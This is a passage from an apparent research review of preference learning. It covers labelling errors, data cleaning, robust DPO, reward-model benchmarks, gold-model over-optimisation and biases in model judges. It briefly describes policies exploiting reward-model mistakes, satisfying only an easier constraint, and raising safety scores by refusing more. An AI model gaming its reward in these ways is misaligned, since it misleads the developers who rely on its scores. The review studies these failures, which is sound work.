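The labellers may instead have judged each clip by how it ended. Yuan and colleagues' instructions for the pen tasks, for example, favour the clip in which the pen ends up at the target angle, but a summed reward can favour a clip in which the pen starts at the right angle and then slips. A technical error that attached the labels to the wrong clips would also produce a figure near 50%. Having new people label the same 100 pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

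The policies still did well. DPPO scored 76.3 and 75.1 on the two datasets, and the method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* scored 70.2 and 89.0. These scores measure the ground-truth reward, so high scores mean the policies did what it rewards, not that the people were right and the reward was wrong. Imitation is a more likely explanation. Both methods keep the policy close to the recordings, some of which are human demonstrations, so a policy can turn the pen well without learning much from the labels. Nobody seems to have tested this by shuffling the labels and seeing whether the score falls.

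The DPPO paper's most striking claim also concerns the pen, where DPPO beat IQL and CQL trained on the ground-truth reward. On the two pen tasks, the paper reports an average of 75.7 for DPPO and 52.6 for IQL with the ground-truth reward. Yuan and colleagues report an average of 81.0 for the same IQL algorithm on the same tasks, which is higher than DPPO's score.

### How rarely researchers test on other people

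Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding language models. They report that fewer than half tested their proposed algorithm on people other than the authors. Of those that used people, only 41% included non-experts, and none described its participants in enough detail.

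Their list marks 22 studies as tested on outsiders and 23 as not, but one paper appears in both groups. Counting it once gives either 21 or 22 out of 44 tested on outsiders. The list also marks Cheng and colleagues' RIME as untested, although five students labelled backflips for it. It is fairer to say that about half of the studies were tested on outsiders.

Most of the human tests were small, with a median of 19 participants among the studies for which the list gives a number. A study also counts as having a human test even if its participants only tried the new method, which is much less than comparing algorithms on human labels.

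Muslimani and Taylor's experiment compares two algorithms. Their method, SDP, takes recordings of random behaviour and assigns every step the lowest possible reward. The reward model learns from these before anyone labels anything, so people don't have to spend time marking down obvious failures. In 36 comparisons with simulated labels, adding SDP to an existing algorithm significantly improved the final score or the speed of learning 23 times, and never made either significantly worse.

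They then recruited 16 people to compare SDP with PEBBLE, the algorithm that had beaten PrefPPO in B-Pref. Seven people gave 40 labels per run to teach a pendulum to swing up and balance, and 12 gave 48 labels per run for a pole on a moving cart. Three people did both. Each person labelled one run of each algorithm, so a careless participant would have affected both algorithms' results. SDP was significantly better on both tasks, in either final score or speed of learning. This is a modest example of a method that came out ahead with both simulated and human labels.

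The tasks were deliberately easy, to keep each session to about an hour and a half. Only three of the 16 participants came from outside computer science, so the study provides little evidence about non-experts. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences between demographic groups, which they consider encouraging for use by the general public. But on the pendulum, SDP's average final score was 642 with computer scientists and 328 with everyone else, and with seven participants even this twofold difference was not statistically significant.

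## How much do labelling errors harm a language model, and does cleaning help?

Language models can tolerate many random labelling errors. In the most direct experiment, performance fell slowly until about 30% of the labels were wrong, and steeply once more than 40% were. Removing suspect labels often improves the trained model, while reversing them usually makes it worse. Most of the evidence for both findings comes from scores given by other models rather than by people.

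### Adding errors on purpose

Language models have no ground-truth reward against which to count labelling errors, so Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a large reward model on human labels and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the large reward model labelled four pairs of them. The researchers then made between 5% and 50% of these labels wrong, trained the smaller model on them with DPO, and measured how often the reward model preferred the smaller model's new answers to its old ones.

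The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and replies to Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% it was worse than before training. The abstract's figure of a 30-point drop in win rate for a ten-point increase in errors applies only to error rates above 40%.

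Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect on reward models instead, by swapping up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% lowered the accuracy of a small reward model (86 million parameters) by only 0.9 percentage points. However, the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% were swapped. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at about 33%.

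These rates count only the added errors, on top of any that the dataset already contained.

Wu treats the gap as the strength of the reward signal and concludes that label errors do serious damage that accuracy doesn't show. But a smaller gap can also mean that the model is correctly less confident. Suppose 73% of people prefer answer A, which corresponds to a gap of 1. If random errors reverse a quarter of the labels, only about 62% of the recorded labels favour A. The gap that best fits those labels is 0.47, about half the original, but A still scores higher.

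The better evidence of harm comes from testing which answers the reward models choose. For each of 200 prompts, each model picked the best of up to 64 answers, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The benefit of choosing shrank as the label error rate rose, and vanished at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks still rose with the number of answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the problem. Pan and colleagues argue that policy training amplifies such errors, because the policy exploits whatever the reward model misjudges.

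### Errors on close pairs

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of labelling error. One kind affected all pairs equally often, while the other two mostly affected pairs with similar scores. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm.

In Wu's experiment, swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' results, possibly because the two studies simulated errors differently. Gao and colleagues' simulated labellers at worst guessed on close pairs, whereas Wu reversed all of them. Guesses give the model no information about what people prefer, but consistently reversed labels train it towards the opposite preference. People probably guess on close pairs more often than they reverse them, so Gao and colleagues'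 simulation seems closer to ordinary human error. It is still odd that reversing the clearest pairs did so little damage, since they should carry the strongest evidence of what people want.

The kind of error matters more for cleaning. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only pairs with a clear gap between the scores. This improved performance when the errors fell mostly on close pairs, but not when they were random and so just as common among clear pairs. The filter worked best when it was moderately strict, though it then discarded over half the data. It also relied on the same reward model that determined the correct labels, and a real developer doesn't have that model. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model and more dropout, both standard ways to stop a network from memorising its training data, generally didn't help.

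### Correcting for a known flip rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) changes the loss so that random errors cancel out on average. Suppose errors reverse each label with a known probability ε. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair in its true order, and L′ the loss for the same pair in reverse order.

The developer sees only the recorded order, so the new loss has to be a mixture: a times the loss for the recorded order plus b times the loss for the reverse. If the label is correct, the mixture equals aL + bL′. If it is flipped, the mixture equals aL′ + bL. The expected value is therefore

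$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]L + \big[(1-\varepsilon)b + \varepsilon a\big]L'$$

For this to equal L, the first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. Solving for a and b gives the robust loss:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For example, if the truly better answer in a pair scores one point higher, L is 0.313 and L′ is 1.313. With ε = 0.2, the robust loss is −0.020 for a correct label and 1.647 for a flipped one. The average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, the same as the loss on clean labels.

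The correction becomes expensive as the flip rate approaches one half:

| Flip rate | Weight on recorded order | Weight on reverse order | Error bound grows by | Labels needed grow by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
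| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 50 times | 2,500 times |

The last two columns follow from Chowdhury and colleagues' upper bounds, 1/(1 − 2ε) for the error and 1/(1 − 2ε)² for the number of labels, which they prove for a simplified policy. When exactly 50% of the labels are wrong, they contain no information and both formulas divide by zero. The same growth probably explains the shape of Gao and colleagues' curve, since a large dataset can make up for a sixfold loss of information but not a hundredfold one.

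Robust DPO pushes the model harder than plain DPO towards every recorded preference, including the wrong ones, and relies on correct labels for similar pairs to outweigh the wrong ones. The loss on any single pair keeps falling as the score gap grows, so training has no natural stopping point if the network memorises its training pairs.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward and reversing 40% of the labels. Robust DPO scored 0.99 out of 1, the same as plain DPO on clean labels. On the reversed labels, plain DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO, which adds the reverse loss instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83. This was a favourable test, since the errors were random and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards. On Anthropic's dialogues, with an assumed 10% of labels reversed, robust DPO improved Llama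 2 7B's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO.

### Thirteen ways to clean

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, introduced PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 methods for cleaning preference data. The methods fall into three groups:

- Model judge: GPT-4o scores both answers and flags the label if it prefers the rejected one.
- Reward models: One version trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and flags the pairs with the lowest average gap in favour of the preferred answer. Another asks six public reward models to vote, and flags a label if all of them, or more than half, reject it.
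- Rules of thumb: Some methods keep prompts whose topic tags are numerous or varied. Others measure how much the prompt helps a language model to predict the answer.

Five of these tests have two versions, one that removes flagged pairs and one that reverses their labels. Yeh and Li applied all 13 methods to four datasets: HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback (which was labelled by a language model). They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset, and a separate reward model scored its answers. The table shows how much each method changed that score, averaged over the four datasets. The average score without cleaning was 5.73.

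| What the method flags | Change if removed | Change if reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels GPT-4o rejects | −0.01 | −0.53 |
| Pairs with a low reward gap | +0.08 | −0.56 |
| Labels all six reward models reject | −1.03 | −0.88 |
| Labels more than half of them reject | +0.98 | −0.82 |
| Prompts with few tags | +0.33 | – |
| Prompts that repeat earlier tags | +0.40 | – |
| Answers that the prompt predicts poorly or too easily | −0.76 | – |
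| Pairs with a small difference on that measure | +0.18 | −0.71 |

Removing pairs did better than reversing them in 16 of 20 direct comparisons. Reversing a pair helps only if the labeller picked the worse answer, not if both answers are harmful or the prompt is meaningless. When Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data.

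Removing labels that most of the six reward models rejected was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets, but chance may have affected the results. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the labels that all six models rejected cut the score from 6.3 to 3.3, while also removing those that a smaller majority rejected raised it to 8.5. It's hard to see why removing fewer labels would hurt so much when removing more helped. Unstable training seems a likelier explanation, and the tables don't show how much scores varied between runs.

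The two tag-based methods also did fairly well, although they don't use the labels. Cleaning can therefore help without correcting any labelling errors, perhaps by leaving better prompts. None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random, a baseline that would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right pairs to remove.

### Does the benefit carry over?

Removal by majority vote worked well across algorithms. Yeh and Li tested it with DPO and seven others. By my count of their results, it raised the reward score in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset, compared with 25 for keeping the prompts with the most tags.

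The benefit of cleaning was less consistent across language models. Yeh and Li trained five models, and removing data by majority vote raised the scores of all five on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but of only three on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 result makes sense, since Nvidia had already filtered that dataset heavily.

In the same results, robust DPO scored lower than plain DPO on all four datasets before cleaning, and cleaning improved it on every one. This may be because natural errors are not random enough for its correction to work, or because its assumed flip rate was wrong.

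The only human evaluation of these results was a check on 50 answers. For the second measure, GPT-4o judged answers to 200 prompts, and Yeh and Li report the share of comparisons that the model trained on cleaned data won or tied. Including ties makes cleaning look more effective than it is. If two models are equally good and tie on 30% of prompts, each wins or ties on 65%. Many of the published figures are between 60% and 70%, so they can't show an improvement without the number of ties.

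The two measures sometimes conflict. With an algorithm called CPO on HelpSteer2, removal by majority vote won or tied 70.5% of comparisons, but its reward score fell from 6.9 to 4.3.

### A mix of easy and hard pairs

Disagreement among people is a different reason to discard a pair, and using it as a filter can backfire. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used pairs of summaries that several people had judged. The votes ranged from an 11 to 11 split on one pair to all 22 people choosing the same summary on another. The researchers trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each. One model used the pairs with the most agreement, one used the pairs with the least, one used a random sample, and one used a set that matched the mix of agreement levels in the full data.

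The matched mix gave the most accurate reward model, and the pairs with the least agreement gave by far the worst. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model benefits from both easy and challenging examples. However, their test pairs were a random sample, so the test set resembled the mixed training set more than the unanimous one. In Metcalf and colleagues' first-round test with a simulated robot, policies trained on randomly chosen pairs also did better at standing and walking than policies trained on the pairs with the most agreement, but not at running, the third task.

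On another dataset, the researchers compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of four qualities. Each figure is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Least agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
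| Matched mix | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The matched mix was best for coherence and relevance but much worse than the high-agreement data for factual consistency. The random sample had the highest average. The study therefore supports keeping a range of agreement levels, but it doesn't show that one mix is best for everything.

This is consistent with PrefCleanBench, because a filter that drops labels that conflict with most reward models' scores can leave many close pairs in place, while keeping only unanimous pairs removes nearly all of them.

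### Using a few clean labels

Robust DPO assumes one flip rate for the whole dataset, but people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues propose a version of DPO in which the chance of a flip depends on the pair. But noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine these separate rates.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels to estimate them. Their method works with single answers labelled good or bad, and allows two kinds of error: μ is the chance that people record a good answer as bad, and ν is the chance that they record a bad one as good. It has three steps:

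1. A small network estimates μ and ν for every answer.
2. The method uses these rates to correct each recorded label, and adjusts the network until the corrected labels match the trusted labels on similar answers.
3. The reward model trains on the noisy labels with a loss that subtracts the expected effect of the errors, as robust DPO does.

With a recorded label r of 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected label is

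$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

For example, if μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a recorded "good" becomes 1.17 and a recorded "bad" becomes −0.5. A truly good answer gets 1.17 in 90% of cases and −0.5 in the other 10%, which averages to 1. A truly bad answer averages to 0.

The researchers kept 5% of the labels clean and added simulated errors to the rest. They measured R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explains. R² is negative when the model does worse than always guessing the average.

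| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Best rival without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best rival with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Much of CleanRM's gain comes from using separate error rates. With a single rate for all answers, its R² on HelpSteer fell to 0.10. CleanRM improves much less over the best competing methods than over no correction, and several of those methods had a lower average absolute error.

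Policies trained against CleanRM's reward model were also safer. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, Qwen3 8B's safety score was 0.79 with CleanRM, 0.75 with the best rival tested and 0.67 without correction. The researchers report only safety in this experiment, and a model can raise its safety score by refusing more often.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the method works on human errors. The simulated flip rates came from a reward model's predictions, so they may be unusually easy for another network to learn. The "clean" labels were the original ones, which also contain errors.

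### Weighting labels by reliability

When several people label each pair, no trusted labels are necessary. Huang and colleagues use their Dawid–Skene estimates to infer the most probable label for each pair, then drop the pairs that come out as ties. They multiply the DPO loss on each remaining pair by a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

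H measures how evenly the vote is split, counting reliable labellers' votes more. It is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. λ controls how much the weights differ. With λ = 1 and four equally reliable labellers, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a 3–1 pair has 0.59, so contested pairs still influence training, but less.

These results are for Llama 3 8B on MultiPref. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks compare a model's answers with those of older GPT-4 models. The AlpacaEval figures correct for a bias towards long answers.

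| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Inferred labels, no weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Weights, no inferred labels | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Drop labels people were unsure of | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the inferred labels, probably because they exclude more pairs from training. Ties made up 29% of the inferred labels, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so the method trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. This fits Yeh and Li's finding that removing doubtful pairs can help.

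Across two datasets, two language models and three algorithms, the method improved 32 of 36 results, 15 of them significantly. Ten of those 15 came from an algorithm called SimPO. The largest gain with SimPO was on HelpSteer2, where Llama's Arena-Hard win rate rose from 6.1% to 26.1%. But Llama had scored 36.9% before any preference training, so it would have been better not to train it on those labels with SimPO.

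### Cleaning can replace people's judgement with a model's

A model that cleans labels can discount a minority's tastes, as Dawid–Skene estimates can. If the model favours short answers, it will flag the labels of everyone who prefers detailed ones. Whether the developer removes or reverses those labels, the dataset will then show unanimous support for short answers, though reversing them keeps more data. If a model judge with the same bias is used for evaluation, the cleaning will appear to have worked.

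*RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label that its model rejected, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries, then used the new labels as the ground truth for all its experiments. To support this choice, it reports that DPO improved a model more with the reversed labels than with the originals. In PrefCleanBench, reversing labels by committee vote also raised the reward score on HH-RLHF, but lowered it on the other three datasets. Even if most of RLTHF's reversals were right, experiments that use them as ground truth partly measure agreement with the model that made them.

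Asking labellers to confirm their choices does not reliably catch errors. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared answers and then explained their choices, but on some pairs the screen showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected.

A better check is to show new labellers a sample of flagged pairs without the original label or the model's output. The sample should also include pairs that the model did not flag, because the new labellers will overturn some of those labels too.

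## What measure decides which language model algorithm has won?

The same training run can look like a success or a failure, depending on the measure. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters against one of their reward models. The language model's average score rose by 17 points on three conversation benchmarks graded by model judges, but fell by four points on five benchmarks with checkable answers. Researchers have no ground-truth reward to settle such a conflict, so they have to choose among several imperfect measures.

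### Accuracy on human labels

The easiest measure to obtain is a reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels, because it doesn't require training a policy. Labelers' mistakes and differences in taste limit this accuracy, and it can also fail to separate strong judges from weak ones. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. When Lai and colleagues tested newer models on these votes, Gemini 3 Pro matched 62.7% of them and the much smaller Qwen3-8B matched 62.2%. On pairs from RewardBench 2, where one answer is right and the other wrong, Gemini chose the right answer 92.0% of the time and Qwen 82.7%.

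Accuracy also measures a reward model rather than a policy, so it can't show whether PPO or DPO trains the better policy. A DPO model's implied scores may rank other models' answers well even if the model itself writes worse answers than a PPO model.

### Reward model benchmarks

Benchmarks use pairs of answers with a defensible right choice instead of everyday votes. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), has pairs in which one answer contains a flaw, such as a bug or a factual error. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the preferred answer in RewardBench always comes first. A judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score unless the evaluator shuffled the order.

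*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the RewardBench test for reward models. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and the reward model usually has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The six categories are factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. A ties question might ask for a colour of the rainbow, and the reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one correct colour to another. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

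Newer benchmarks are more specialised. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists one for long documents and another, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), that tests whether a reward model can follow one user's criteria when two answers are about equally good overall. Researchers often report results on several benchmarks. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) evaluates its reward models on six benchmarks and its policies by two win rates from model judges.

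### Does accuracy predict a good policy?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each one in turn played the "gold" reward model, a stand-in for human judgement, and the other nine were tested against it. The researchers measured how much of the improvement from training on the gold scores a policy kept when it trained on another model's scores instead. They and several other groups then compared the policies' results with the reward models' accuracy:

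| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Measure of the policy | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 answers | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best of n answers | Gold reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward model | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
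| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Gold reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The reward model's accuracy predicts the result fairly well, probably because the language model would have written all of those answers anyway. Reinforcement learning is harder to predict because it moves the language model away from the answers it would have written. It is also easier to predict results across 113 reward models of very mixed quality than to choose among a few good ones.

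Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor policies, but reward models that scored anywhere from 50 to 68 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they were built on a different base model from the policy. The researchers therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a top reward model rather than using the model itself.

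The correlation of 0.77 is the only one based on human votes, but it covers only nine policies, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Accuracy on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, which is a reason not to choose among top reward models by that benchmark. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the votes slightly better than its average did. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any weak spot. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites such results as a reason to design leaderboards that expose shortcomings.

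The low correlations in *R-Align* depend on a single policy. Two of the reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were within a point of each other on all three accuracy tests, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Among the other six policies, the published scores give correlations between 0.65 and 0.81. Accuracy therefore ranked the other six reward models reasonably well but did not predict the collapse, which is what a developer most needs to foresee.

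Lai and colleagues explain the collapse by examining the reasons these reward models write before giving a verdict. RRM-32B often picked the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points. On one test, 59% of its correct verdicts had bad reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A stricter score, which counts a verdict only if the reason is also sound, correlated with policy quality at 0.92 or higher. That is promising, but it rests on seven policies. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest, also supplied the reference reasons and did the marking.

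### Gold reward models and over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) popularised gold reward models. Its gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the policies' scores from the gold model.

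As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers fitted these curves to the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. With 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gold score falls to 0.75. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

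The result of comparing two algorithms depends on when training stops, because one may lead early and then fall behind as it starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A fair test must therefore compare performance throughout training or use a stopping rule chosen on separate data. Stopping both at the same KL divergence from the starting model doesn't make the comparison fair, because reinforcement learning moves much further from that model than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement.

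More labels delay the decline, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. When labels are the bottleneck, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The allowed divergence should grow with log M as well. If two algorithms get the same labels but one is allowed to drift too far, its poor result may reflect that setting rather than the algorithm.

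A gold reward model makes such experiments affordable, but it can't show what people would prefer. In the 2022 experiments, the gold and proxy models also came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may have shared errors that human labellers don't make.

### Win rates judged by people

Human votes are the most direct measure of what people prefer. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is also the training signal, so training and evaluation tend to fail together. For example, if labellers favour a confident tone, voters with the same taste will call a more confident policy an improvement.

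Comparing algorithms by votes also takes many votes, because the differences between algorithms are often small. Frick and colleagues collected about 190 votes for each pair of models, which gives a margin of error of seven percentage points. The best and worst of their nine trained policies were 44 points apart on the Arena scale, which means the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. That is within the margin of error of an even split, so they could rank the policies only by pooling the votes from all pairs.

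Suppose algorithm A's answers are truly better than algorithm B's in 52% of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting this lead, at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

With p = 0.52, n is about 4,900. Suppose the judge makes random mistakes 16% of the time, the rate that 73% agreement between two people would imply. A's measured win rate is then 0.52 × 0.84 + 0.48 × 0.16 = 51.36%, so its lead over 50% shrinks from 2 points to 1.36, and n rises to about 10,600.

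### Win rates judged by models

A model judge makes ten thousand comparisons affordable, which is the main reason to use one. Casu and colleagues compared six model judges with five people. Chance-corrected agreement between the judges and the people ranged from 0.21 to 0.32, while each person's agreement with the other four ranged from 0.30 to 0.41. The best judge therefore agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another. When a judge and a person both picked a side, they agreed 69% to 75% of the time.

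LLM judges change many of their verdicts when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts from four judges. Ai and colleagues asked eight frontier models to judge where an advertisement should go in an answer. Even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their verdicts, though these were hard pairs that differed in little except the advertisement's position. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that models trained as judges could be more sensitive to order than general ones when evaluating code. Reward models don't have this problem because they score each answer separately.

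Not all of these reversals come from the order. When Casu and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the same pairs again with the answers in the same order, it changed its verdict on 116 of 438. An evaluator who only swaps the answers would count this randomness as order bias.

A judge can also be very consistent and still wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, and were too high by 23 and 10 points out of 100. The nine human raters agreed almost perfectly with one another, so human disagreement can't explain the gap. These are old, weak judges, and the answers came from GPT-2, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

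### Why bias is worse than noise

Order bias is fairly harmless if the evaluator shuffles the answers, because each algorithm then benefits from it equally often. It then acts like random error, which more comparisons can overcome. Shuffling doesn't cancel out length bias, because one algorithm may write longer answers than the other, whichever order the answers are shown in.

Suppose A truly wins 52% of the time, but B's answers are longer. On 10% of the pairs, the judge picks B's answer only because of its length, and it is right about all the others. A's measured win rate is then 0.9 × 52% = 46.8%. This judge is right on about 95% of the pairs, compared with 84% for the judge that makes random mistakes, but it favours the wrong algorithm. After about 1,900 comparisons, there is an 80% chance that B's lead will be statistically significant, and further comparisons will make the evaluator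 more certain of the wrong result.

| Judge | A's measured win rate | Comparisons needed to detect A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 52.0% | 4,900 |
| Decides 24% of pairs by position, shuffled | 51.5% | 8,500 |
| Wrong at random on 16% of pairs | 51.4% | 10,600 |
| Decides 53% of pairs by position, shuffled | 50.9% | 22,200 |
| Picks B for its length on 10% of pairs | 46.8% | No number is enough |

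A's lead would disappear even if the judge picked B for its length on only 4% of the pairs.

A judge's overall agreement with people therefore isn't enough to show that it can compare two algorithms. The evaluator also needs to know whether the judge's mistakes favour one of them, which requires human votes on a sample of the same pairs. Statistical corrections for length, such as AlpacaEval 2's, can't easily separate padding from useful detail.

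Length is a poor guide to correctness. Frick and colleagues tested a simple baseline that used length to choose between a right and a wrong answer. It scored 46% on average and 31% on programming problems, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics problems and programming tests avoid most of these biases because a program can check the result. Shang and colleagues point out that these checks are imperfect. Automatic mathematics graders usually check only the final answer and sometimes misread it, and a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

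Partial credit can also mislead. In one experiment, each answer had to satisfy two constraints, and a policy rewarded for each constraint separately sometimes learned only the easier one. That policy would seem to improve when measured by the share of constraints satisfied, even if it hardly ever produced a fully correct answer.

The larger limitation of checkable tasks is that they leave out most of what people use a chatbot for. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy on human votes was a better predictor of how much people liked the resulting policy than its accuracy on checkable answers.

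Checkable tasks are most useful for catching losses that a judge overlooks. In the *R-Align* training run with conflicting results, the policy's score on Arena-Hard doubled from 26.5 to 53.1, while its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 67.6 to 58.3. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the drop amounts to about three questions, but the policy also did worse on the other four checkable benchmarks, which included programming and science. Large gains on the three conversational benchmarks still raised the average over all eight from 53.9 to 57.6. By that measure the run was an improvement, but a developer who wanted a mathematics assistant would have been better off with the original model.

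## Which algorithms come out ahead for language models, and does the order hold?

No algorithm for training language models on preferences is consistently the best. When researchers tune several methods equally, many of the claimed differences shrink or disappear, and those that remain vary with the model, the task and how answers are graded. Very few experiments test whether the ranking also depends on who labelled the data. In the main one, from 2023, four methods ranked in the same order with human and simulated labels, except with one type of simulated labeller.

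### What a fair comparison holds equal

To compare two algorithms fairly, researchers need to give them the same starting model, prompts, labels, amount of tuning and evaluation, and similar computing time. Li (2026) argues in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that papers introducing algorithms use different models, datasets and benchmarks, so their results can't be combined into a ranking.

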